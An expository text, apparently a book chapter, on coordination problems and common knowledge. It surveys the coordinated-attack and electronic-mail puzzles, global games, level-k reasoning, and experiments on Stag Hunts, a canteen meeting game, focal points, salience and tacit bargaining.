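Unravelling can also happen without messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced a kind of model called a global game in 1993, and Morris and Shin later developed it. In a global game, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. Suppose a joint attack is worth *x* to each general and a lone attack is worth *x* − 3. When *x* is 1, these are the gain of 1 and loss of 2 used above. If *x* is below 0, nobody should attack. If it is above 3, each general should attack even alone. Between 0 and 3, if both generals know *x* exactly, both attacking and both staying are equilibria.

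Now suppose each general's estimate of *x* contains a small independent error, and neither has prior reason to expect one value of *x* more than another. Each general then thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than her own. Generals with estimates below 0 stay. A general whose estimate is exactly 0 therefore thinks the other will stay with probability at least 1/2. She expects a payoff of at most 0 − 3/2 from attacking, so she stays too.

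The boundary now moves up to 1.5, because if everyone with an estimate below *b* stays in camp, a general whose estimate is *b* can expect at most *b* − 3/2 from attacking, which is negative when *b* is below 1.5. Working down from 3 in the same way shows that everyone with an estimate above 1.5 attacks, so only one equilibrium survives. When *x* is 1 and the errors are small, both generals almost certainly stay in camp, even though they may both be quite sure that a joint attack would benefit them. The result doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so even tiny ones have this effect, but with no errors at all both equilibria return.

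The surviving action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either. In Hi-Lo that action is Hi, so private errors can also lead players towards the better outcome. The argument also requires the private estimates to be accurate compared with anything the generals learn publicly. A precise enough public report of *x* can bring back both equilibria, and the generals then need some way to choose between them again.

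Coordination is harder still when there are many options. Morris and Shin consider players who each choose a point on a continuous scale and want to be near one another, though some points are better for the group than others. If the best point is common knowledge, they can all choose it, and move together when it changes. With only common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone always to pick the same point, regardless of which is best, so their convention cannot adapt to circumstances. Morris and Shin suggest that this makes coordination especially hard for conventions such as languages.

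### A general who might be a fanatic

Lederman finds it absurd that two sensible generals could exchange seventeen messages and still stay in camp. He accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

In one treatment of coordinated attack, it is common knowledge that a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will attack, and that any general who attacks notices that he is attacking. If both generals are rational and attack, each believes that both are attacking. For each to believe that each believes this, each must also believe that the other is rational. Every further level of belief in the attack requires another level of belief in rationality. If their belief in each other's rationality stops after some finite number of levels, they can attack without common belief that they will.

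Lederman imagines generals who have never met. Each worries that the other may be a fanatic who will attack regardless of the harm to his soldiers, and each worries that the other has the same worry about him. They exchange notes, each promising to attack only if he expects the other to attack too. The notes establish only a couple of levels of belief in rationality. In some versions of the story, the generals can then rationally attack, though they could not if they had common knowledge of their rationality.

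For the electronic mail game, he constructs a similar model with probabilities. Suppose South thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that North is reckless and will attack after sending a single message, even though she should expect to lose 0.58 by doing so. Otherwise she is cautious and waits until she has sent two. Once South has received one message and replied, he thinks there is a 0.47 chance that a cautious North has sent her second message. He therefore puts the total probability that she attacks at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47, or 0.79. This is above two-thirds, so it is rational for him to attack. A cautious North who thinks South probably reasons like this can attack after her second message. In the full model, two rational players who are each certain of the other's rationality can attack after sending two messages each, because North suspects that South may doubt her rationality.

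This works only if the doubt is substantial. With these numbers, South must think there is at least a 37 per cent chance that North is reckless. If both players took it for granted that the chance was one in a hundred, the unravelling would continue. Lederman can extend the model to put the doubt at any higher level, so that the generals needn't distrust each other at all, but it is hard to say what real people believe at the sixth or seventh level. His stated view is that *some* assumption of common knowledge is at fault, and he uses rationality only as an example. One could instead deny, for instance, that it is common knowledge that the generals draw every conclusion their beliefs support.

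Lederman's more general argument doesn't depend on the details of this model. A person can be rational without being certain that anyone else is, just as she can be rational without being certain of the laws of physics. Economists assume common knowledge of rationality because it makes their models tractable, much as physicists treat a moving body as a single point. Such simplifications are usually harmless, but they shouldn't be taken as literally true. On Lederman's reading, the two results prove only that *if* players have common knowledge of their rationality and of the other background facts, they need common knowledge to coordinate. Morris, in *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge*, is more favourable to the models and argues that insights from such puzzles help explain how people coordinate under uncertainty.

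### How many messages would you wait for?

Like Roman and Columba, a general mostly needs a good prediction of what the other will do. In his doctoral thesis, Lederman imagines an angel who visits each general separately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Both can then attack, though neither knows what the other has heard.

Less strict reasoners can make such a prediction directly from the number of messages. Suppose North has sent five messages and received four, so she isn't sure whether South has received four or five. She gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. From her general sense of people, she thinks he would attack with probability 0.6 after four messages and 0.8 after five. The overall probability that he attacks is then 0.53 × 0.6 + 0.47 × 0.8, or about 0.69, which is just enough. She reaches this figure without asking what he thinks she thinks.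 Lederman says it is better here to be "bounded and victorious, than boundless and inert". People in laboratory versions of the game often take the risk after only a few messages.

Players who reason about each other for only a few steps also end up attacking. In a level-k model, suppose that a level-0 player attacks as soon as he or she knows the enemy is unprepared. A level-1 North waits until she has sent two messages, because after sending one she thinks the probability that South has received it is only 0.47. A level-2 South expects this and also waits until he has sent two. A level-3 North and a level-4 South each wait until they have sent three. Every two further steps of reasoning add one message to the wait, so only players who reason without limit never attack.

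This account has to assume where the reasoning starts, as level-k models always do, and the generals may also stop at different depths. If North attacks after sending two messages and South waits until he has sent three, North will attack alone on about 22 per cent of the nights when the enemy is unprepared. The generals therefore still need to reason in roughly the same way. A long exchange makes this requirement easier to meet, since after seventeen messages both have sent enough to attack, even if one was waiting for two and the other for three.

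## A loudspeaker, a messenger and a canteen: how people act at different levels of knowledge

According to standard theory, the two generals will not attack however many messages arrive, while Lederman thinks sensible people would attack after a few. In several experiments that bear on this disagreement, researchers vary how much each player knows about what the other knows and record who takes the risk of trying to coordinate.

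### Hot dogs need buns

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) gave participants imaginary choices with the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for smaller game alone. Each participant played a baker who could work alone for a smaller but certain profit or bake hot dog buns. The buns earned more, but only if the butcher made hot dogs, which he did only when the price was high enough.

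The conditions differed in how the two of them learned of a good price. The descriptions and rates below come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

| How the news arrives | Shared knowledge of the price | Bakers who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger tells only the baker | none that the baker knows of | about 10% |
| The messenger tells both, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker knows | one level | just under half |
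| The butcher also knows that the baker knows, but not that the baker knows that he knows | two levels | just under half |
| A loudspeaker announces it to everyone | common knowledge | the most of the four |

The one-level and two-level conditions have the same structure as the plain and the overheard whisper about A's gift. In both conditions, a baker who bakes buns is taking a considerable gamble. With two levels, as far as the butcher knows, the baker may have heard only the price, and only about 10 per cent of bakers in that position baked buns. A butcher who guessed this would make no hot dogs, and a baker who expected the butcher to guess it would not bake buns, yet nearly half of the bakers in the two-level condition did.

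The payoffs should also affect whether people try to coordinate. Suppose the baker earns 2 by working alone. If he bakes buns, he earns 3 if the butcher makes hot dogs and nothing otherwise. He should bake buns only if he thinks the butcher is at least two-thirds likely to make hot dogs. If he would earn 8 instead of 3, a one-in-four chance is enough. Thomas and colleagues varied the payoffs, but *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2025) reports that participants' attempts to coordinate did not vary with them.

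Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as "a distinct cognitive category" that licenses them to coordinate. Participants' indifference to the payoffs fits this conclusion, since someone who treats an announcement as permission to go ahead doesn't need to work out the odds. But participants may also have been indifferent because they paid little attention to imaginary profits.

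Members of the same group have also tested the idea in other settings, including indirect speech, embarrassment and the bystander effect, in which people are slower to help when others could do so. A 2019 review by De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, treats coordination as a major form of mutualism, in which people benefit both themselves and others, and distinguishes it from altruism, in which they give something up to help others. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) cites that review and the experiments for the finding that people are far more likely to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that convey a few levels of knowledge. In one set of Stag Hunt scenarios, a public smoke signal worked better than a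 sequence of one-way messages. Pinker is an author of most of this work, so it isn't independent replication.

### Coffee before nine

Thomas and colleagues told their participants exactly who knew what. People usually have to work this out for themselves, and Bolander and colleagues designed a game to test whether they can.

Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each sees only her own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and her office. Both want to have coffee together, but going to the canteen makes sense only if the other goes too. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to her office.

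A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that her colleague arrives at 8:30 or 8:50, so she knows that both are early enough. But if he arrives at 8:50, he has to allow that she might arrive at 9:00, which is too late. She can therefore be sure of only one level of shared knowledge. If she arrives at 8:30, she can be sure of two levels, and if she arrives at 8:10, four. No arrival time gives the pair common knowledge that both are early. The toy sailboat example uses the same chain of reasoning, with steps of ten centimetres down the mast instead of ten minutes. But in the canteen game the rules fix the size of each step, so nobody can dispute the margin.

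Bolander and colleagues reason backwards from nine o'clock. A player who arrives at 9:00 must go to her office. If she arrives at 8:50, her colleague may be arriving at 9:00, and because a mismatch carries a large penalty, she should go to her office too. If she arrives at 8:40, he may be arriving at 8:50 and going to his office, so she should go to hers. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10, so both should always go to their offices.

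The step at 8:50 is weaker than its counterpart in the electronic mail game. A general who stays in camp gets 0 whatever the other does, while a player who goes to her office at 8:50 mismatches if her colleague arrived at 8:40 and went to the canteen. If early arrivals go to the canteen, she has an even chance of a mismatch in either place, and a match in the canteen is worth more. Going to the canteen whenever one arrives before nine is therefore also a stable plan, as long as both players follow it.

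The argument proves that no plan involving the canteen is safe. Suppose someone who arrives at 8:10 goes there. Then her colleague must go there if he arrives at 8:20, so as not to miss her, she must go there if she arrives at 8:30, so as not to miss him, and so on until one of them has to go at 9:00, when the canteen is forbidden. So for some pair of arrival times, one of them must go to the canteen and the other to the office. Bolander and colleagues also prove that the best plan for the pair is either always to go to the office or always to go to the canteen before nine, depending on the payoffs.

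### What a mismatch cost

Each player started with a bonus of $10 and lost some of it every round. The loss depended on both players' choices and on how sure she said she was that her colleague had made the same choice. She picked one of five answers, which counted as probabilities from 0.5 to 0.99. Here are the losses in dollars for three of those answers.

| Outcome | "Very certain" (0.99) | "Somewhat certain" (0.75) | "Very uncertain" (0.5) |
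|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the canteen before nine | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Both in their offices | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| A mismatch, or the canteen at nine or later | 9.21 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

Two players who always went to their offices and always said they were very certain would each keep $9.80 after ten rounds. If both instead went to the canteen whenever they arrived before nine, they would end up in different places in one round in six, when one arrived at 8:50 and the other at 9:00. Saying "very certain" every time would then cost each of them about $1.54 a round.

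Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paired them for up to ten rounds. They also ran the game with 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds with a starting bonus of $30 in play money.

Nearly everyone who arrived at 9:00 or later went to the office. The canteen made up about half the choices at 8:50 and about 90 per cent at 8:40. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86 per cent of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs chose different places.

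The Mechanical Turk players kept an average of $2.36 of their $10, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any bonus left. The students did better but still lost around three-quarters of what they started with. Experience did not help much. Over successive rounds, players who arrived at 8:40 kept choosing the canteen about 90 per cent of the time, and those who arrived at 8:50 about 50 per cent. Mechanical Turk players avoided the canteen a little more after a mismatch, but that only moved later mismatches to earlier arrival times.

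Going for coffee explains only a minor part of this loss. According to the table, if a pair always went to the canteen before nine but said "very uncertain" at 8:50 and 9:00, when they had an even chance of a match, each would lose about 41 cents a round on average. The Mechanical Turk players lost $1.59. They were less sure at 8:50 than at earlier times, but Bolander and colleagues judge that they were still much surer than they should have been.

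The scoring rule even gave players who chose the canteen a reason to understate their confidence, because a mismatch doubled their penalty. A player who thought a match 80 per cent likely would have lost least on average by saying "slightly certain", which counted as 62.5 per cent. Players probably didn't calculate this, but it means the rule can't explain why they claimed to be so sure.

### A safe time that doesn't exist

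After the game, Bolander and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they could have agreed beforehand on a time when it was safe to go to the canteen. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time.

This is almost exactly what a virtual bargainer is supposed to ask herself. The two colleagues want the same thing, and with these payoffs the best agreement is for both always to go to their offices. Hardly anyone found it. The participants also differed over the time they would have agreed on. If both players make 8:50 their last time for the canteen, they mismatch in one round in six, but if one of them stops at 8:30 instead, they mismatch in one round in three. So the players needed common reasoning as well as common knowledge, and imagining an agreement didn't reliably lead them to it.

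Bolander and colleagues also asked whether, for someone who arrives at 8:10, it is common knowledge that both colleagues arrived before nine. Eighty-nine per cent of participants said yes, which is wrong in the technical sense. They may have meant only that both people would know it, which is true, and the researchers acknowledge that the everyday phrase is looser.

Even common *p*-belief is low in this game. A player who arrives at 8:50 thinks there is only an even chance that her colleague is early too, and this doubt affects what players can believe about each other at every earlier arrival time, as it does in the electronic mail game. Whenever both arrive before nine, they have common 0.5-belief that they did, but they do not have common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.5. An even chance is enough to support the plan of meeting whenever both are early, but far too low to justify saying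 "very certain" at every level.

Bolander and colleagues also tried a version without the coffee, in case people had chosen the canteen because they liked it. Workers on Mechanical Turk can't be sure their partner has read the same rules, or is even human, so this version used twelve students in a classroom, who heard the rules read aloud. Each pair received cards with consecutive numbers from 2 to 10, and each player secretly chose a white or a black stone. Two black stones earned each player $1. Two white stones earned each player $2, but only if both cards were below 9. After any other outcome, the players lost everything they had won so far.

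The students chose white about 20 per cent of the time with an 8, which corresponds to 8:50, and more than 90 per cent of the time with a 6. With a 5 or lower, none of them chose black. In interviews, most said white was safe below a certain number, usually around 6 or 7, though some realised as they talked that this was wrong. Only one student doubted from the start that such a number existed. The group was very small, and the threat of losing everything took time to have an effect because players have nothing to lose in the opening round. Still, a taste for coffee clearly doesn't explain the result.

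### Five people who might join a protest

*Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, 2018) studied the same problem in larger groups. In a simplified model of a protest, 165 Mechanical Turk workers in groups of five decided whether to join a group event. Staying out paid 50 units. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing if they didn't, so it was worth joining when the chance of success was above one in three. Some subjects needed at least one other person to join, and others needed at least three.

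In the most informative comparison, all five members of the group were linked to one another. Some subjects saw the whole network and everyone's requirements, so they could tell that all five had the same information. Others saw only their own links and their neighbours' requirements, and could not tell what their neighbours knew about one another. For subjects who needed three others, theory predicts that everyone joins in the first case and nobody in the second. Without messages, 61 to 79 per cent joined when they saw the whole network and 59 to 79 per cent when they didn't, depending on how many of their neighbours needed only one other person. The difference was not statistically significant, so common knowledge had no visible effect here.

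Messages had a large effect. Some subjects needed only one other person to join, but their neighbours all needed three. When these subjects saw only their own links and nobody could communicate, 86 per cent of them joined. When members could send "I will participate" or "I will NOT participate" to their neighbours, only 18 per cent did. Where everyone could see the whole network, between 79 and 95 per cent of subjects joined without messages, and almost all joined with them.

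Subjects could act on the messages without common knowledge, although Korkmaz and colleagues credit the messages with creating it. The other four members of a subject's group were computer programs, but the subjects didn't know this. The programs followed the theory and announced their choices truthfully, so a subject who read the messages learned what her neighbours would do. She could act on that without any view about what they knew of her, much like a general who has heard from Lederman's angel.

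Korkmaz and colleagues call the subjects' expectation that others would join "irrational". That is harsh, because the subjects got no feedback between rounds and so could not learn that their partners were following a theory. If the other four had been people who each independently joined 59 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison above, at least three of them would have joined about 46 per cent of the time, well above one in three. The subjects may therefore have been quite good at predicting one another, even though they predicted the programs poorly.

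The advantage of public information has exceptions. Korkmaz and colleagues cite six experiments by Giovanna Devetag, Hykel Hosni and Giacomo Sillari in which, under particular conditions, people coordinated more often with two levels of knowledge than with common knowledge.

### What players may have been thinking

Someone who goes to the canteen at 8:30 may believe that she and her colleague have common knowledge. Or she may see that they don't, but expect him not to notice. Bolander and colleagues accept that the choices alone can't show which explanation is right, but they favour the first because of the interviews and the answers about a safe time. They call this illusion of common knowledge, when only a few levels of shared knowledge exist, the "curse of shared knowledge", and present it as a plausible conjecture.

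Her choice was a good one whether or not she had worked out the whole argument. A player who had worked it out and went to her office at 8:30 would have missed a colleague arriving at 8:40 about nine times in ten. Always going to the office is the best plan only if both players follow it, and nobody had reason to expect that. These reasons support her choice, but they don't justify how certain she was.

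De Freitas and colleagues concede a similar gap in the loudspeaker experiments, which don't prove that people coordinate because they reason about what others know. Corals release their eggs and sperm together by responding to the full moon, without thinking about one another. A public announcement might prompt people to act just as directly.

To test the reasoning itself, De Freitas and colleagues showed people short scenes and asked what the characters believed. In one, Edward and his neighbour Sally are watering their garden together when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Sally learns of the crash by phone and hears that Edward saw it, but he doesn't know that she knows. The 60 participants included in the analysis rated how sure they were that Edward held various beliefs, on a scale up to 100. When the neighbours saw the crash together, the average rating was 87.7 for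 the belief that it had happened, and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for beliefs about each other's knowledge nested two, four and six levels deep. Ratings for the nested beliefs were far lower when Sally had learned of the crash by phone.

They then presented a belief nested eighteen levels deep, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in holding it. After the public crash, 63.3 per cent said he would, compared with 23.3 per cent after the phone call. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. The corresponding figures were 89.5 per cent when the guards could see each other watching and 17.5 per cent when neither could see the other.

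These results are good evidence for something like Lewis's common reason to believe. People can see that an open event supports beliefs at any depth, even when they can't hold those beliefs in mind. But the participants only judged what characters believed and didn't have to coordinate with anyone, so the studies don't show whether people use the same inference when they choose how to act. Many participants also credited the characters with unjustified nested beliefs, which is the error Bolander and colleagues suspect people make in the canteen.

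Common knowledge isn't necessary for trying to coordinate, since players tried with one level of knowledge and sometimes with none. Nor is it necessary for succeeding most of the time, as the pairs who arrived before 8:50 showed. It is necessary for a guarantee of meeting in the canteen, which many players thought they had. The experiments greatly strengthen the other half of Chater's claim, that two agents will find it hard to assess what they have in common. De Freitas and colleagues give another example in a footnote. De Freitas and Pinker had assumed that a character in Sally's position, who knows what Edward saw although he doesn't know that she knows, could support two levels of nested belief. The questions for the second study were based on that assumption until Huang found the mistake.

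## Strangers asked to pick the same label: many possible bases, and which one is shared

The two colleagues in the canteen game could never have common knowledge that both were early. In the problems Schelling set for *The Strategy of Conflict*, both players know all the facts, and both know this. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if an unseen partner named the same side. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. He also asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

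To do better than chance with the coin, the players need a description that picks out one side, such as "the one people mention first", and each has to expect the other to use it. The New York problem has too many such descriptions. Grand Central was a famous station, but the Empire State Building was the tallest building in the city. Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and their trains came into Grand Central. Visitors from elsewhere could reason just as well and choose the Empire State Building.

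### The same question, asked in two ways

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put questions of this kind to two groups. People in one group could answer however they liked. Those in the other group each tried to give the same answer as an anonymous partner in the room.

A convenient measure of success is the matching index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If $n_i$ people out of $N$ gave answer *i*, the index is

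$$M = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

The formula subtracts 1 because nobody can be paired with herself. If 50 people split 40 to 10 between two answers, the index is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9)/(50 × 49), or 0.67. An even split gives 0.49, and a split of 30 to 20 gives only 0.51, so the index can be close to one half even when people clearly prefer one answer.

*Common salience* (Geurts 2015) lists the most common answers, with percentages consistent with groups of 88 and 90 people. The indices below count only these answers, so the full figures would be slightly higher.

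| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match | Index, free | Index, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35%, daffodil 14%, daisy 10% | rose 67%, daisy 13%, daffodil 7% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Any colour | blue 39%, red 33%, green 13% | red 59%, blue 28% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11%, 1969 6% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10%, 10 6% | 1 40%, 7 14%, 10 13% | 0.03 | 0.20 |

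Mehta and colleagues also asked people to name any day of the year. Rasmusen (2017) reports in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* that 6 per cent of those answering freely wrote 25 December, compared with 44 per cent of those trying to match someone else's answer.

Suppose A was born on 14 March. That may be the first date she thinks of, but B has no reason to think of it. If she writes 14 March, she will match almost nobody, while 25 December would match more than two partners in five. The answers about years may show people avoiding this mistake. When participants chose freely, their most common answer was 1971, probably the birth year of many of them, but it dropped out of the top three when they were trying to match.

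### Guessing first thoughts or looking for a rule

A could reach 25 December in two ways. She might ask which date is most likely to come into B's head. Mehta and colleagues call this secondary salience, as distinct from primary salience, which is what stands out to A herself. Or she might ask which date would seem natural to anyone looking for a way to match, which they call Schelling salience.

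The answers about numbers favour Schelling salience. Someone who correctly guessed other people's first thoughts would write 7, but when people tried to match, nearly three times as many wrote 1 as wrote 7, though few had picked 1 freely. There is only one smallest positive number, so anyone looking for a rule will soon find it. The colours are weaker evidence. Blue was the most popular free answer and red the most popular match, but blue led the free answers by only about five people, so someone could easily have thought red was the usual first choice.

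In *Salience Reasoning* (2008), the philosopher Postema argues that Lewis and Schelling had in mind the search for a rule, which he considers a form of common reasoning. He adds that guessing what others will think of first requires something similar. Models of such guessing usually assume that everyone makes the same estimate. If A believes most people think of 7 first and B believes they think of 2, both can guess carefully and still pick different numbers.

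The evidence on which method people use is mixed. Postema cites experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which the search for a rule better explained the choices of students in Amsterdam, while guessing first thoughts better explained those of students in Nottingham. If this difference is real, two students, one from each city, might fail to pick the same label even if they noticed the same things about the options.

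The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that salience gives nobody a reason to choose anything. Even if A and B have common knowledge that an option stands out to both, each still has to predict what the other will choose. Geurts replies that her standard of rationality is too strict, because people's reasoning is limited and it is rational for each to take the other's limits into account. The experiment partly supports him, since anyone who knows that 44 per cent of people will write 25 December has a good reason to write it too, whatever those people's reasons are.

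### Twelve wooden blocks

A can search only among the descriptions that occur to her. Bacharach based his variable frame theory on this limit, in which a player's frame is the set of attributes she thinks about when she looks at the options. Her perception and habits determine her frame. She then plays rationally, but in the game as she frames it.

Suppose two players in separate rooms see pictures of the same twelve wooden blocks and win a prize if they pick the same one. Four blocks are red and eight are blue, and the difference is obvious. The players have a one in four chance of matching if both pick a red block at random, and a one in eight chance if both pick a blue block at random. They can therefore treat "pick a red one" and "pick a blue one" as the two options in a Hi-Lo game, where red is Hi. The theory still needs a reason for both players to choose Hi, which team reasoning was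 supposed to provide.

Now suppose that two of the blue blocks have a wavy grain. A player who hasn't noticed the grain can't decide to pick a wavy block, though she might pick one by accident. A has noticed it, and she thinks B has noticed it with probability *v*. She can compare two plans:

- If everyone who notices the grain picks a wavy block, and everyone else picks a red one, she matches B with probability *v*/2.
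- If everyone picks a red block, she matches him with probability 1/4.

The wavy blocks are the better choice only if *v* is above 1/2. If there were just one wavy block, she would match B with probability *v*, so the threshold would fall to 1/4. Choosing from a smaller class of objects makes a match more likely only if both players think of that class.

In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) tested the theory experimentally and confirmed most of its claims about coordination games. As the theory predicted, players who could match only by picking at random from some class of objects weighed the size of the class against the chance that their partner would think of it.

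Even if A and B had common knowledge of how every block looks, A would still have to estimate *v*. She also can't account for a pattern that B has noticed and she has missed. Two artificial agents may not even have the same names for the options.

### A difference of two per cent

So far, the players have cared only about matching. Schelling thought labels would also help when each player preferred a different match. He argued that if a mismatch is much worse than the smaller share, players can discipline themselves to accept that share when the label points to it.

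Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). According to Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), payoff differences as small as 2 per cent pushed coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

Crawford and colleagues use a level-k model to explain how people can do worse than chance. Suppose a level-0 player leans towards the match that pays her more. A level-1 player expects this of her partner and chooses the match that pays the partner more, since she loses little by doing so. A level-2 player expects her partner to do the same for her, so she chooses the match that pays her more. If a fraction *y* of all players choose the match that pays them more, two players match with probability 2*y*(1 − *y*), which is at most one half and is only 0.42 if *y*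 is 0.3. In this model, labels affect choices only when a player's own payoffs are equal.

People don't always reason like this. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) showed this in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, using games with three possible matches. In one game, the matches paid the two players (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 8), and no label stood out. The first two matches are mirror images, so players who chose either had at best an even chance of matching, worth 4.75 on average. Two players who chose the third would be sure to match and would get 9 and 8, but only 5.6 per cent of players chose it. When the third match paid (9, 9), 69 per cent chose it, although the level-k model predicts that nobody above level 0 will. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people look for what is best for the pair more readily when it also gives more equal payoffs,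 and less readily when it is worse for both players than another match.

Isoni and colleagues studied a game that looks more like bargaining. 118 students at the University of East Anglia saw a table on a screen with two discs they could claim. Each player had a base on her own side of the table. If the players claimed different discs, each received the value of her disc. If their claims overlapped, neither received anything. In half the scenarios, each player had a different disc nearer to her base, a cue for each to claim the nearer one. In the other half, both discs were equally far from the two bases.

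The students got no feedback until the end, so Isoni and colleagues calculated how often each student's claims would have fitted those of her possible partners. In the table, "opposed" means the same disc was worth more to both players.

| Values of the two discs to each player | One disc nearer each player | Neither disc nearer |
|---|---|---|
| £10 and £10 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| £10 and £11, opposed, both players know | 0.58 | 0.47 |
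| £5 and £16, opposed, both players know | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| £10 and £11, each knows only her own values | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| £5 and £16, each knows only her own values | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| £10 and £11, neither knows which is which | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| £5 and £16, neither knows which is which | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Nearness still helped when the players' interests were opposed, so Crawford and colleagues go too far if they mean that labels only break ties. But a conflict over £1 removed about two-thirds of the benefit. Isoni and colleagues suggest that each player uses either focal-point reasoning or level-k reasoning, and that conflict makes focal-point reasoning less likely. They cite van Elten and Penczynski, who examined players' reasoning directly and found more level-k reasoning when interests conflicted and more team reasoning when they didn't. Conflict may therefore affect whether two players reason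 in the same way, as well as what each wants.

### Private values that players could not ignore

Isoni and colleagues expected players who knew only their own values to do better than players who could see that their interests were opposed. The first group did no better, and with values of £10 and £11 it did significantly worse. Question marks hid the other player's values from this group, so each player could tell that her own were private. Two players who both took the nearer disc regardless of its value would have succeeded every time, while two who both follow their own values succeed only half the time. Yet among students who claimed a single disc, 66 per cent claimed the one worth £11 to them, and 82 per cent claimed the one worth £16.

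This is some of the best evidence for Chater's warning about private information. It also counts against his suggestion that people try to exclude information they recognize as private from what they treat as common.

Using the private values was sometimes sensible, though. Suppose A's nearer disc is worth £5 to her and the farther one £16. She should take the nearer disc only if she thinks there is more than a 16/21, or 76 per cent, chance that B will take the one nearer him. Only 62 per cent of single-disc claims in these games were for the nearer disc, so A was right to try for the £16. If the nearer disc is worth £10 and the farther one £11, the threshold is 52 per cent. In those games, 67 per cent of single-disc claims were for the nearer disc, so A should have taken it even when it was worth only £10 to her. But about half the students whose nearer disc was worth £10 claimed the other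 one.

When neither player knew which disc was worth more, the two discs had the same expected value to both players, as in the game with equal values. Isoni and colleagues therefore predicted that players would coordinate equally well, but success fell from 0.80 to 0.64 or less. The mere possibility of a conflict seems to have drawn some players away from the label.

A label can make coordination harder even when both players prefer the same outcome. In one game, both players earned £11 if each took the farther disc and £10 if each took the nearer one. When neither disc was nearer, the chance of coordinating was 0.66. When one was nearer, it fell to 0.56 because some players chose by nearness and others by payoff, though either basis would have worked if both players had used it.

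### Learning which agreement is in force

Players who meet repeatedly can see which basis their partner is using. *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) models virtual bargainers who use this evidence to choose between several equally good agreements.

They tested it on a 30-round version of the game in which players can let a coloured die decide who presses a button. One player is red and the other blue, and both see the die roll before each round. Pressing moves 2 points from the partner to the presser. If only one player presses, both also receive a bonus of 5, so the presser gets 7 and the partner gets 3. If neither presses, each gets 1, and if both press, neither gains anything.

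The players might tacitly agree to press when the die shows their own colour, or when it shows their partner's. They might ignore the die and take turns, or one of them might always press. In the model, a player keeps a tally *v* for each kind of round, such as odd rounds or red rounds. A tally goes up by 1 when her partner presses in a round of that kind and down by 1 when he doesn't. The attraction *U* of pressing, and the probability that she presses, are

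$$U = -w_1 v_{\text{odd or even}} - w_2 v_{\text{colour}}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ represent how much attention she pays to turns and colours. Suppose she considers only colours, with a weight of 0.5, and her partner has pressed in all three red rounds and neither of the two blue ones. In the next red round, *U* is −1.5 and she presses with probability 0.18. In the next blue round, *U* is 1 and she presses with probability 0.73. If he does the same with her moves, they will tend to settle into a pattern.

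The first experiment analysed data from 118 people. The die could also come up yellow, and the payoffs varied from round to round. People pressed 72 per cent of the time when the die showed their own colour, 58 per cent when it showed yellow and 45 per cent when it showed their partner's colour. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5 per cent in the first round to 67.8 per cent in the last.

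The main alternative to the agreement model was simple reinforcement learning, in which a player repeats choices that were rewarded. Le Pargneux and colleagues fitted both models to each person's choices. The agreement model reproduced 67.0 per cent of the choices and reinforcement learning 61.5 per cent. But the agreement model has one more adjustable parameter. On the stricter of two measures that penalise extra parameters, it was the best model for 24 people, and reinforcement learning was the best for 30.

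The second experiment had fixed payoffs and a die with at most two colours, and the agreement model did much better. It reproduced 73.6 per cent of choices, compared with 59.7 per cent for reinforcement learning. On the stricter measure, it was the best model for 44 of 126 people, compared with 18 for reinforcement learning. Le Pargneux and colleagues call their analyses exploratory and have not yet tested the model against more sophisticated models such as level-k.

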